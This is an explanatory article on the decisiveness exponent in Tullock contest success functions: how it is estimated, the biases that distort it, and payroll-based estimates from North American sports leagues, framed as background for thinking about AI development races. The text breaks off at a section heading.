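# How decisive is spending in contests? Estimates from sports, elections, litigation, war and R&amp;D, and what they suggest for AI development races

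## What the decisiveness exponent measures

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend money, labour or other resources to win a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Spending more raises the chance of winning but may not guarantee it. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the field by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists advertising, patent races, lobbying, litigation, wars, political campaigns and sports among the settings that economists have modelled as contests.

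Every such model needs a contest success function, a rule that turns each rival's effort or spending into a probability of winning. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 article on rent-seeking, which is spending to obtain a privilege rather than to produce anything. Tullock's function has an exponent, written here as r, that sets how strongly a spending advantage affects the odds of winning. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, called it the decisiveness parameter. Other writers call it the discriminatory power of the contest, or the mass effect parameter, and use the letters m, μ or γ. Few AI development races have finished and could be used to estimate r, so values from sports, elections, litigation, war and R&D are a natural starting point.

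### The Tullock function

Suppose that two companies, A and B, apply for one government licence. A spends $2 million on the engineers, lawyers and lobbyists who prepare its application, and B spends $1 million. If x₁ is A's spending and x₂ is B's, A's probability of winning is

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. A holds two thirds of the tickets, so it has a 66.7% chance of winning. With r = 2, the function first squares each company's spending, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and A's chance rises to 80%.

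For any number of rivals, the probability that rival i wins is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / Σⱼ xⱼʳ

where the sum runs over all the rivals, i included. If a third company enters and also spends $1 million, A's chance falls to 50% with r = 1 and to 66.7% with r = 2. In the second case A remains four times as likely to win as B, just as it was before the newcomer arrived. That is a real restriction, since a third candidate in an election may take votes mainly from one of the other two, and Jia and colleagues cite empirical work suggesting that many actual contests violate it.

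The bigger spender can lose a contest when luck also affects performance. In one model, each rival's performance is effort multiplied by luck, and the best performance wins. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, give some sources of this luck, such as when ideas happen to reach researchers and which reviewers happen to be available for a grant application. If luck follows one particular family of distributions, the model yields exactly the Tullock function, and r measures how little luck varies. When luck varies widely, r is low and the rival who makes more effort often loses.

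Jia and colleagues also describe a case, due to Baye and Hoppe, that produces r = 1. Firms pay for research trials, each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution of values, and the firm with the most valuable idea wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs two thirds of the trials has a two-thirds chance of winning.

### The exponent as an elasticity of the odds

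The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. In a contest between two rivals the denominators of the Tullock function cancel, which leaves

p₁ / (1 − p₁) = (x₁ / x₂)ʳ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(odds) = r × ln(x₁/x₂), a straight line with slope r. The exponent is therefore an elasticity, the percentage change in the odds for each 1% change in relative spending. If r = 0.5, a company that raises its spending by 1% while its rival's spending stays the same improves its odds by about 0.5%.

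The effect of a change in odds on the probability of winning depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a company's probability from 50% to 66.7%, but from 90% to only 94.7%. The table shows the effect of different spending leads in an otherwise even contest.

| r | Chance with 10% more spending | Chance with twice the spending | Odds with twice the spending | Chance with ten times the spending | Spending ratio needed for a 90% chance |
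|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.5% | 53.5% | 1.15 to 1 | 61.3% | about 59,000 |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 58.6% | 1.41 to 1 | 76.0% | 81 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% | 2 to 1 | 90.9% | 9 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 80.0% | 4 to 1 | 99.0% | 3 |
| 4 | 59.4% | 94.1% | 16 to 1 | 99.99% | 1.7 |

The last column is perhaps the easiest way to understand the scale. No realistic budget gives a 90% chance of winning at r = 0.2, while a spending lead of about 73% is enough at r = 4.

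When r = 1, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and exponents below 1 "poor-rewarding". In its model, the winner takes the resources of both sides. If the two sides start with 2 units and 1 unit, the richer side still has 2 units on average after the contest when r = 1, but 2.4 when r = 2 and about 1.8 when r = 0.5.

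When r is 1 or less, each additional dollar adds less to the chance of winning than the dollar before it. When r is above 1, each additional dollar at first adds more than the one before, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calculated exactly where this stops. For r = 3, it stops when a side has spent about 79% as much as its opponent and has a one-third chance of winning.

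As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which every rival has the same chance of winning, whatever it spent. As r grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder always wins. A large finite r comes close to this second limit. At r = 50, a 10% lead in spending gives a 99% chance of winning. Hirshleifer points out that the Lanchester equations, a classic model of military attrition, are a case of the second limit, since the larger force (adjusted for fighting effectiveness) is certain to win.

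The exponent depends on which input the analyst treats as effort. Money affects a contest through what it buys, such as lawyers, players, soldiers or advertisements, so Jia and colleagues treat effort as the output of a production process that has spending as an input. If the odds in a contest depend on each side's talent with r = 2, and talent grows with the square root of payroll, then the same contest has an exponent of 2 for talent and 1 for payroll.

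### Advantage weights

Rivals who spend equally do not always have equal chances. A football team may play at home, a candidate may already hold the office, and a litigant may have the law on its side. An advantage weight a for each rival takes account of this:

p₁ = a₁x₁ʳ / (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ), so that the odds are (a₁/a₂) × (x₁/x₂)ʳ

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so B's weight can stay at 1. A's weight then multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level of relative spending, while r determines how much the odds change when relative spending changes.

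Suppose A's weight is 99 and r = 0.2. With equal spending, A wins 99% of the time. A's chance rises to 99.1% if A doubles its spending and falls to 98.9% if B doubles its spending instead. To make the contest even, B would have to spend more than nine billion times as much as A. If r is 4 and the weight is still 99, A again wins 99% of the time at equal spending, but B can cut that to 86% by doubling its budget and can make the contest even by spending a little over three times as much as A. The two contests look identical when the rivals spend equally. An observer who saw only that A usually outspends B and usually wins could easily mistake the effect of a large weight for that of a high exponent.

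The amount of spending needed to match an advantage also depends on r. A weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling spending when r = 1, quadrupling it when r = 0.5, and multiplying it by 32 when r = 0.2. Even a modest built-in advantage is therefore very expensive to overcome when spending is not very decisive.

Some theorists also let the exponent differ between rivals (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*). No single number then describes how decisive the contest is.

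### The difference form

In Tullock's function only the ratio of the efforts matters. A contest of $2 million against $1 million has the same odds as one of $2 billion against $1 billion. In his 1989 paper Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the gap matters:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k sets how decisive spending is, as r does in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives a 59.9% chance of winning, whether the totals are 20 against 10 or 1,010 against 1,000. The Tullock function with r = 1 gives 66.7% in the first case and 50.2% in the second.

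Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. First, it implies that a side which commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything, whereas a nation that surrenders usually keeps something. In one of his numerical examples of the difference form, with k = 0.04, one side commits 65.8 units and the other commits none but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Second, he held that additional force in battle is most valuable at parity, where it turns a slightly smaller army into a slightly larger one. The difference form has this property, but the ratio form always makes additional force most valuable somewhere short of parity, as in the 79% figure above.

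He expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an open, uniform battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit wars where there are refuges, information is poor and the victors tire.

The difference form has its own drawback for comparisons between fields, because its k depends on the unit of measurement. A value per soldier can't be compared with a value per dollar, and even switching from thousands of dollars to millions changes the number. The exponent r has no unit. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, mentions several papers that modified the difference form because it responds badly to changes of scale. The two forms are still closely related, since replacing each effort in the difference form with its logarithm gives the Tullock function, with k in place of r.

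### A probability of winning and a share of a prize

The number p can be either a rival's probability of winning the whole prize or the fraction the rival receives of a divisible prize, such as a market or the votes cast. In the licence example with r = 1, A would win the entire licence two times in three under the first meaning, and receive two thirds of the permitted business every time under the second. A receives the same amount on average in both cases, but under the first meaning A gets nothing one time in three.

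People also behave differently under the two rules. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020), pairs of laboratory participants competed for 100 units of experimental money. In some contests p was a participant's probability of winning all of it, and in others p was their share. Theory predicts the same effort in both if players care only about their average earnings. The participants put in more effort when the winner took everything, and their earnings were lower and more unequal.

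An exponent for shares measures something different from an exponent for victories. Suppose that a candidate who spends twice as much as an opponent can expect 51.7% of the vote, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1 for vote shares. If votes are otherwise very predictable, that candidate is nearly certain to win, and the exponent for winning the seat is far higher than 0.1. If unpredictable swings of ten points are common, the candidate's chance of winning is only slightly better than even.

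### How the exponent affects spending

The exponent also influences how much rivals choose to spend. Suppose the licence is worth $8 million to each of two equally placed companies, and both currently spend the same amount. If one spends 1% more, its chance of winning rises by about r/4 percentage points, which is worth $20,000 at r = 1. The increase is worthwhile as long as it costs less than that, so each company has reason to keep raising its spending until it reaches $2 million. The same reasoning gives $400,000 each at r = 0.2 and $4 million each at r = 2, where their combined spending equals the full value of the licence. In every case both companies still have a 50% chance of winning, because their efforts cancel out.

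The calculation does not hold for r above 2, because each company would then be spending more than its half chance is worth. One of them may then prefer to stay out, or both may vary their spending unpredictably. Cason and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to performance, which let them calculate how much players should spend when the better performance always wins. In the less noisy version of their experiment, each player should in theory spend 50 units for a prize of 100, compared with about 12 units when p is a probability and r = 1.

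However, a higher exponent does not always mean more spending. If one company in the licence example has an advantage weight of 99 and r = 1, the same reasoning implies that each company spends about $79,000 instead of $2 million, since neither can do much to change a nearly settled result. Drugov and Ryvkin cite work on two unequal rivals in which total effort peaks at an intermediate value of r, and this value is lower when the rivals are more unequal. They also cite a model with free entry in which a higher r can reduce the number of rivals who take part. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* describes a similar effect in the difference form. As the contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants bid up to the value that the second-keenest contestant puts on the prize, and any others eventually drop out.

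When contests repeat, a high exponent can also concentrate power. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer argued that each success makes further success more likely, so one side is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low. If winning one round leaves a side with 10% more to spend than an otherwise equal rival, its chance of winning the next is 52.4% at r = 1 and 59.4% at r = 4.

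## How the exponent is estimated and what distorts it

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from records of who spent what and who won, from the amounts that rivals chose to spend, or from studies designed to measure something else. Several common data problems bias the estimate in a predictable direction, so a reader can often tell whether a published figure is more likely to be too low or too high.

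### Regressing wins on relative spending

The simplest method uses the straight line from the Tullock function. With an advantage weight, the line becomes

ln(odds) = ln(a) + r × ln(x₁/x₂)

where a is the first side's weight relative to the second's. The slope of the line is r, and its height at equal spending is ln(a).

Suppose that companies which already hold a licence defend it against a challenger in 300 separate competitions.

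| Holder's spending relative to challenger's | Log of the ratio | Holder's wins out of 100 | Odds | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 86 | 6.1 | 1.82 |

The odds roughly double each time relative spending doubles, so r is about 1. At equal spending the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the holders have an advantage weight of 1.5. An exponent calculated from inputs and results in this way is a direct estimate.

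Real data seldom include 100 contests at the same spending ratio, and the odds can't be calculated from a single win or loss. Researchers therefore use logistic regression, which finds the values of r and a that make the whole record of wins and losses most probable. This fails if the bigger spender won every contest, because a higher r then always fits better.

The method also needs many contests. If one side typically outspends the other by about 65% and the true r is 1, an estimate from 400 contests has a standard error of about 0.2, so most estimates will fall between 0.6 and 1.4. With 40 contests, the standard error is more than 0.6, and an estimate could easily be below zero or above 2.

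The line is straight only if the Tullock function is correct. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a theoretical paper on contests between teams, gives an alternative in which the log-odds are z/2 + tanh(z)/10, where z is the log of the effort ratio. The slope is 0.6 when the teams make equal efforts and falls towards 0.5 as their efforts become more unequal. A regression on data from such a contest would give a slope between these values, and the error would hardly matter. The error matters more when the slope changes a lot and the data cover only a narrow range of spending.

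### Inferring the exponent from spending decisions

A structural estimate works backwards from the link between the exponent and spending, using what rivals chose to spend as evidence about r.

In a Tullock contest, an extra dollar raises a rival's chance of winning by r × p(1 − p)/x, where p is its current chance and x its current spending. As in the licence example, the rival stops where an extra dollar brings in just one dollar of expected winnings, which for a prize worth V means

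r × p(1 − p) × V / x = 1

Two equally placed rivals each have p = ½, so each spends x = rV/4. Rearranging gives r = 4x/V. If the two companies competing for the $8 million licence each spend $1.2 million, then r = 0.6. Equally placed rivals together spend r/2 of the prize, which is 30% here.

The formula stops working above r = 2, because average combined spending can then equal the whole prize no matter how high r is. If two rivals together spend the full value of a prize, an analyst can conclude only that r is probably 2 or more.

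When one rival has an advantage, the general formula is r = x / (p(1 − p)V). Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, tested a case with r = 1, a prize of 200 units and a weight of 7/3 for one player. In theory, both players should spend 42 units and the stronger one should win 70% of the time. The general formula then gives 42 / (0.21 × 200) = 1, while the formula for equal rivals gives 0.84. With a weight of 99, the formula for equal rivals would give 0.04 when the true r is 1.

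The analyst also has to know what the prize is worth (V). Spending depends on r and V only through their product, so companies competing for $8 million at r = 1 spend the same as companies competing for $4 million at r = 2. Fonseca gives the example of a patent, which is worth the profits it brings in over its lifetime. Those profits depend on costs that the firm doesn't publish. If the analyst values the patent at twice what the firms expect, the estimate of r will be half what it should be.

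Estimates of r can also be wrong because people do not always spend what the theory predicts. In Fonseca's experiment, total spending exceeded the prediction in every version of the contest, and individual players tended either to spend heavily or to nearly drop out. Some earlier experiments he reviews also found overspending, but one that gave players a table of their expected payoffs found spending close to the prediction. If players facing r = 1 spend 40% too much, a structural estimate of r will be 1.4. Fonseca also shows that spending can rise at the same r if players dislike earning less than their rival. Risk aversion can raise or lower spending.

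The order of moves also affects spending. If the stronger player in his experiment moved first, theory predicts that this player would spend 86 units and the other nothing. When both move at once, each spends 42 units, even though r and the weight are the same.

More recent work does not assume that the analyst knows everyone's costs. Huang and He (2021), in *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests*, showed how to estimate both the success function and the distribution of rivals' private costs. Shakhgildyan (2023), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty*, did this without assuming the Tullock form. She first takes contests with similar spending ratios and calculates how often the first side won, which gives the success function directly. She then uses that function and the rivals' chosen spending to infer what the spending cost them. Both papers apply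 their methods to US House elections.

These newer models estimate decisiveness largely from the record of who won, so they share some of the problems of ordinary regression. Shakhgildyan assumes that the luck and reputation affecting the result are unrelated to either side's spending or costs. A popular candidate who finds it easy to raise money would violate that assumption. The assumption that rivals spend as theory predicts can be at least partly tested. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether observed efforts could have come from an equilibrium, and uses the Tullock contest as one example.

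### Converting other results into an exponent

Most studies of money and winning never mention r. They report, for instance, that 10% more spending raised the chance of success by one percentage point. The conversion formula is

r = (dp/d ln x) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the change in the probability of winning divided by the change in log spending, holding the rival's spending constant. The denominator adjusts for the starting probability.

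If 10% more spending raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the numerator is 0.01/0.095, or about 0.105, and r is 0.105/0.25 = 0.42. If the same increase raises the chance from 90% to 91%, r is about 1.2, almost three times as high. Converting an estimate to r therefore requires the starting probability, and the average probability over all contests is a poor substitute when some are close and others are not.

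For larger changes, dividing the change in the log-odds of winning by the change in log spending works better. If doubling its budget raises a company's chance of winning from 80% to 95%, this method gives r = 2.25, while the formula for small changes gives only 1.35.

Some other common results need an extra step:

- When a study reports the effect of an extra dollar, the analyst multiplies it by the level of spending to get the numerator. A gain of two points from $100,000 implies r = 0.8 for a close contest with budgets of $1 million, and 0.4 for one with budgets of $500,000.
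- A probit regression replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. If the study used the log ratio of inputs, multiplying its coefficient by about 1.6 gives r for an even contest. At a 90% chance of winning the multiplier is about 1.95.
- When the rival reacts, the measured effect understates r. If a 1% increase by one side leads the other to add 0.5%, relative spending has risen by only about 0.5%, and the unadjusted conversion gives half the true exponent.

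### From money to performance

Many direct estimates use an input other than money, such as points scored or the number of soldiers. The exponent on money is then

exponent on money = exponent on performance × elasticity of performance to money

The elasticity is the percentage change in performance for each 1% change in spending. If performance is proportional to xᵉ, where x is spending and e is the elasticity, the ratio of two sides' performances is (x₁/x₂)ᵉ. Raising that ratio to the power r gives (x₁/x₂)ʳᵉ, so the exponents multiply. An exponent of 10 on performance and an elasticity of 0.1 give an exponent of 1 on money. If money hires staff and staff produce performance, r is multiplied by two elasticities, that of staff with respect to spending and that of performance with respect to staff.

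In baseball, for example, the exponent for runs can't be used to predict the effect of payroll until someone measures how runs respond to payroll. Points scored during a game also include much of that game's luck, so they tend to look more decisive than anything a team could buy beforehand. Errors in the two estimates also multiply. If the elasticity in the example could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the exponent on money could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, even if the exponent on performance is exactly right.

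*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes an army's fighting capacity as the output of many inputs, including soldiers, weapons and logistics. Each input then has its own exponent. If the exponents are 0.6 for soldiers and 0.3 for artillery, doubling both has the same effect as doubling a single input with an exponent of 0.9. An estimate based only on soldiers will also be 0.9 if armies with more soldiers always have proportionately more artillery. That figure is correct for increasing both together, but it overstates the benefit of adding soldiers without adding artillery.

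### Errors in measuring effort

Noisy measures of effort bias estimates of r towards zero. If r = 1 and one side always spends exactly twice as much as the other, the bigger spender wins two thirds of the time. But if the recorded spending ratio is equally likely to be double or half the true one, about half of these contests will appear in the records as 4 to 1 and the rest as 1 to 1.

Where the records show a spending ratio of 4 to 1, the side recorded as spending more outspent its rival by only 2 to 1, and its odds of winning are 2 to 1. A fourfold lead therefore appears only to double the odds, which implies r = 0.5. The contests recorded as equal fit the same line, since each side wins half the time. The regression fits the data well but gives half the true exponent of 1.

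The estimate is roughly the true r multiplied by the share of the variance in the recorded log ratio that comes from real differences in spending. In this example the share is one half. Errors that change both sides' recorded spending by the same proportion cancel in the ratio, so if every company hides half its spending, the estimate is unchanged.

Jia and colleagues stress that researchers can rarely observe effort directly and have to use a substitute. Studies of war have used the number of personnel, and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler suggested casualties as a measure of effort in civil wars. But a side can suffer heavy casualties because it is losing, which is a more serious problem than random error. Hindsight can similarly distort expert ratings. Jia and Skaperdas discuss battle data in which military historians who knew the result rated each army's morale and leadership. A historian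 who credits the winner with high morale because it won will make morale look too decisive.

### When spending depends on the expected result

Spending affects the outcome of a contest, but it also responds to how the contest is likely to go. This problem, called simultaneity, can make estimates of r much too high or much too low.

Suppose a company's true r is 1 in all its contests. In safe contests, it has an advantage weight of 9 and spends the same as its rival, so its odds are 9 to 1. In difficult contests, it has no advantage and spends twice as much as its rival, so its odds are 2 to 1. An analyst who can't see the weights will see odds of 2 instead of 9 where relative spending is twice as high. The analyst will therefore estimate an exponent of about −2.2, which wrongly implies that spending more makes the company less likely to win.

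Now suppose that investors prefer to back likely winners. The company matches its rival's spending when it has no advantage, and investors let it spend twice as much as its rival when it has a weight of 9. Its odds are even in the first case and 18 to 1 in the second, so the estimate is about 4.2. Unmeasured quality that attracts money always biases the estimate upward in this way. Better products, stronger candidates and more talented research teams attract funds partly because they were already likely to win.

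Even a quality unrelated to spending can distort the estimate. In an industry where r is 1 throughout, half the companies might be favourites with a weight of 9 and half outsiders with a weight of 1/9. If they all match their rivals' spending, they win 50% of their contests on average. If they all spend twice as much as their rivals, the favourites' chance rises from 90% to 94.7% and the outsiders' from 10% to 18.2%, for an average of 56.5%. An analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart would calculate an exponent of 0.37. That exponent correctly predicts the effect of doubling a company's spending when nothing else is known about the company, but it is too low for any particular company.

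Spending can also change during the contest, and Jia and Skaperdas give two examples from war. An army that is sure of victory may hold back its reserves, which lowers the winner's recorded effort and makes the estimate of r too small. The estimate is too large if the losing army gives up hope and stops fighting, because the loser's recorded effort is then low. They expect this to matter less in large battles, where both sides commit their forces to win, than in the smaller engagements within them.

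*Women and Competition in Elimination Tournaments* (2005) found evidence of something similar among individuals in professional tennis. In uneven matches, the favourites won more games and the underdogs performed worse. If underdogs try less hard because they expect to lose, their low effort is partly a result of their weakness, and performance during the match doesn't measure effort alone.

### Instruments and excluded data

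One remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes relative spending but has no other connection with the contest's outcome. Suppose a government awards research grants by lottery. Winning a grant raises a company's spending relative to its rivals by 20%, after any reaction from them, and improves its odds of success by 10%. Dividing the log change in odds by the log change in relative spending gives r = 0.095/0.182, or about 0.52. Better companies had no greater chance of a grant, so quality does not distort the estimate. Random accounting errors do not bias it either, because they average out among both lottery winners and losers.

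Good instruments are scarce. Jia and colleagues mention that conflict researchers have used rainfall. Rain can affect a farming country's income and therefore what it can spend on an army, but it would not be a valid instrument for effort in battle if mud also slowed the attackers. Even a valid instrument is of little use if it barely changes spending, because the analyst then divides by a number close to zero, and small chance variations in the results produce huge changes in the estimate of r.

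The other remedy is to leave out contests in which spending probably responded to the result. In a study of professional basketball, for example, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players then. The study also excluded games after 31 March, when some teams already know their final position.

However, excluding games with a large lead can bias the estimate. In these games, a much stronger team has often performed as expected, so removing them leaves a sample in which the stronger team has done unusually badly. This would pull r towards zero for an input that the team chose before the game, such as payroll. Some contests also never enter the data, since litigants may settle and hostile governments may reach a bargain before fighting. Controlling for quality, or comparing the same two rivals at different times,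 avoids this particular problem but removes only the advantages that the researcher can measure or that stay constant.

### What good data would look like

The economist Uwe Sunde listed standards for contest data in a 2003 study of professional tennis. Jia and colleagues apply these standards to contests in general and say that many data sets violate them.

1. However one divides the contestants into two groups, someone in each group should have beaten someone in the other. If one group never loses to the other, the data put no upper limit on its advantage.
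2. The contestants should be individuals. A team's performance also depends on how well its members work together, and members may leave the effort to others. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made less effort in a group than alone.
3. Each contest should have two sides, which rules out coalitions.
4. Everyone should know the prize and the characteristics of the contestants in advance, as they do in most theoretical models.
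5. The analyst should be able to remove long-term effects, such as benefits that a win brings in later contests.

Tennis meets most of these conditions, while a world war or a race to develop a new technology fails nearly all of them. The cleanest estimates therefore tend to come from the contests least like those where r matters most to governments and investors. Data from a long period are also harder to interpret because technology can change r during that time. Jia and Skaperdas note that the usual statistical tests for a change at an unknown date have little power and mostly work only for linear models.

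### Choosing a functional form

Every method except Shakhgildyan's first step requires the analyst to choose a formula. The usual candidates are Tullock's ratio form, Hirshleifer's difference form (logit), and the probit form, which also depends on the difference in efforts but uses the normal distribution. Jia and colleagues conclude that these forms can hardly be distinguished using real data. They cite one comparison in which probit did considerably better than logit on three data sets, and another in which logit did better on all six data sets. A later survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

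After rescaling, the logit and probit curves differ by no more than about one percentage point anywhere. Detecting a gap of that size at a single level of relative effort would take roughly 10,000 contests.

The ratio and difference forms also give nearly identical results when rivals spend similar amounts. If one side spends 110 and the other 90, the ratio form with r = 1 and the difference form with k = 0.01 both give the bigger spender a 55.0% chance of winning. In general, multiplying k by the typical level of spending gives the equivalent r. With spending of 1,000 against 100, however, the ratio form gives 90.9% and the difference form 99.99%. Data from contests with similar spending can't show which form is right, so an estimate of r is little guide to the effect of very large spending leads unless the sample includes some.

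Jia and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison. To compare two formulas, the analyst calculates how probable the observed results were under each one, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters, and takes the ratio. On a commonly used scale, a ratio of 10 to 1 counts as strong evidence and 100 to 1 as decisive. Using this method, Jia found that probit fitted his basketball data best. He also derived a single formula that contains the ratio and difference forms as special cases, and Sung-Ha Hwang used a similar approach for battles.

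Analysts must also choose how to treat draws. In one function that Jia and colleagues describe, side 1 wins with probability x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + c × x₂ʳ), where c is greater than 1, and side 2's chance has the same form. With r = 1 and c = 2, equal rivals each win a third of the time and draw the rest. If side 1 doubles its effort, it wins 50% of the time and side 2 wins 20%. An analyst who discards the draws will find odds of 2.5 to 1 and estimate r as 1.32 instead of 1. In another function from the same survey, draws add a constant to the denominator for both sides, and discarding them does not bias the estimate.

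Jia and colleagues' 2013 survey described the empirical literature on these functions as small. Researchers have since added some much larger data sets. *An application of contest success functions for draws on European soccer* (Yildizparlak, 2018) used 10,569 football matches from 12 seasons to compare functions that allow for draws. It measured each team's input as the average market value of its lineup.

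*How does size matter for military success?* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) uses the developer's records of 19,229 battles fought in an online virtual world in January 2011. It compares four functions, and in the one that fit best, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two forces relative to their size. Like Tullock's function, it gives the same odds when both sides double their forces. The developer's records avoid most of the measurement error in historical data, but they do not fully remove simultaneity, because players who can choose their battles may attack mainly when they expect to win.

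## Sports: payrolls, talent and points

Sports leagues come closer than most fields to providing the data needed to estimate r. The same teams meet repeatedly under fixed rules, most games have a winner, and salaries or market values show roughly what each side put in. The exponents below are direct estimates unless the text describes a conversion. They do not all measure the same thing, because some studies use payroll as the input, others use the market value of the players on the field, and the best-known formula in baseball uses the runs each team scored.

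### Payrolls in four American leagues

*Fundamentals and Optimal Institutions* (Gonzalez-Eiras, Harmon and Rossi, 2017) applied one method to the four largest North American leagues: the NBA (basketball), the NHL (ice hockey), the NFL (American football) and MLB (baseball). It took payrolls for four seasons from a salary survey designed for comparisons between sports, and results from 19,539 regular-season games. It used logistic regression to relate the home team's wins to the log of the ratio of the two teams' payrolls. The slope is r for a single game.

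| League | Games | r (standard error) | 95% range for r | Chance of beating a team with half the payroll | Home advantage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 4,679 | 1.54 (0.36) | 0.83 to 2.25 | 74% | 1.45 |
| NHL | 4,116 | 0.74 (0.20) | 0.35 to 1.13 | 63% | 1.21 |
| NFL | 1,024 | 0.66 (0.56) | −0.44 to 1.75 | 61% | 1.37 |
| MLB | 9,720 | 0.16 (0.06) | 0.05 to 0.28 | 53% | 1.15 |

The chances in the table ignore home advantage. The home weights come from a second version of the regression, in which the exponents hardly change (the NBA's rises to 1.59). Based on these weights and exponents, an away team needs a payroll about 26% higher than its host's to have an even chance in the NBA, and about 2.4 times its host's in MLB.

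The difference between the exponents for basketball and baseball is much too large to be due to chance. The evidence that hockey has a lower exponent than basketball is weaker, because a gap that large would appear about one time in 18 if the two exponents were equal.

The NFL estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, because each team played only 16 games a season and payrolls were so similar that few teams spent twice as much as an opponent. The data are compatible with an exponent of zero and also with one higher than the NBA's. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues calculate that they would need more than twice as many seasons to rule out football having the highest exponent of the four. They also cite an earlier comparison of whole seasons by the economist Stefan Szymanski, who found that results were most sensitive to pay in the NFL and least in MLB.

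Even in the other leagues, the evidence is weaker than it would be if every game were an independent test of the effect of spending. A club that recruits badly for its money plays all season with the same players, so its poor recruiting affects all 82 games. The standard errors in the table account for this. Treating every NBA game as independent would reduce the standard error from 0.36 to roughly 0.12.

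Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues suggest that r differs between sports because of details in the rules, such as how often each team gets to attack and how much luck affects scoring.

They mainly wanted to explain why leagues regulate spending so differently. In their model, a team that hires better players makes the whole league more attractive to fans but takes wins away from its rivals. The second effect grows with r, so leagues in sports with a high r have more reason to restrain spending. The NFL shares about 61% of its revenue between teams and the NBA about 50%, compared with 15% in MLB and 6% in the NHL, although the NHL also has a strict limit on payrolls. Taking all the rules together, they rank the NFL as the most regulated league, followed by the NBA, the NHL and MLB. The estimates of r fall in the same order, except for the NFL's. But four leagues are a small sample, and the rules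 may have influenced the estimates.

### What payroll misses

The regression assumes that a unit of talent costs the same for every team in a league. Salary caps and rookie contracts can break this assumption because they affect some teams more than others.

A salary cap can narrow differences in payroll more than differences in talent. Payrolls in the data averaged about $110 million in both the NFL, which has a hard cap, and MLB, which has none, but the standard deviation was $13 million in the NFL and $42 million in MLB. Suppose one team has twice the talent of another but pays only 41% more, because the league limits what it can pay its stars. If r is 1 for talent, the better team's odds of winning are 2 to 1. An analyst who sees only payrolls will estimate r as 2, because odds of 2 to 1 are the payroll ratio of 1.41 squared. Strict rules could therefore produce a high estimate of r for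 payroll, which would reverse the explanation that Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues propose. Their view that r is a property of the sport, hardly affected by league rules, is more plausible for talent than for payroll.

Rookie pay may have the opposite effect. American leagues hold a draft in which teams take turns choosing new players, generally with the weaker teams first. If the early picks are bargains, as is commonly believed, weak teams with low payrolls have more talent than their spending suggests, and r for payroll comes out too low. But Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues cite research on the NFL by Cade Massey and Richard Thaler which found that players drafted later gave better value for their salaries. Either way, cheap contracts make payroll a noisier measure of talent, and such random errors pull r towards zero.

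Clubs also differ in how much they get out of equally good players. *Transforming talent into performance* (Henriques Pereira and Lang, 2025) models a league of two clubs in which coaching, tactics and medical care affect how much each unit of talent contributes. The model assumes r = 1, and each club's efficiency acts as an advantage weight. Efficiency also raises or lowers the amount clubs choose to spend, depending on what they are trying to achieve.

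Suppose the two clubs have equally large markets and both want to maximise profit. If one is four times as efficient, the formulas imply that it spends half as much as its rival and still wins two thirds of the time. An analyst who ignored efficiency would conclude that r is −1. Now suppose both clubs want to win as much as possible without losing money. A club that is 25% more efficient then spends 60% more than its rival, because its victories bring in revenue that it can spend on players. It also wins two thirds of the time, but the analyst's estimate of r would be about 1.5. Wages were between 65% and 98% of revenue in Europe's five biggest football leagues in 2021. If that means clubs there care more about winning than about profit, estimates from European football are more likely to be too high than too low.

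Payroll also doesn't measure how hard players try. *Effort Levels in Contests* (Dobson, Goddard and Stähler, 2008) studied 12,216 matches in the top four divisions of English football, using fouls and yellow and red cards as signs of effort. Teams committed more fouls when they were evenly matched. Away teams also committed more when the match could affect promotion, relegation or a place in a European competition.

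Fouls would be a poor input for estimating r, though. Weaker teams commit more of them because they spend more of the match defending, so a simple regression could make it look as if trying harder loses games. Dobson and colleagues set the exponent at 1 rather than estimating it, and used their model to predict effort.

### Salaries on the court

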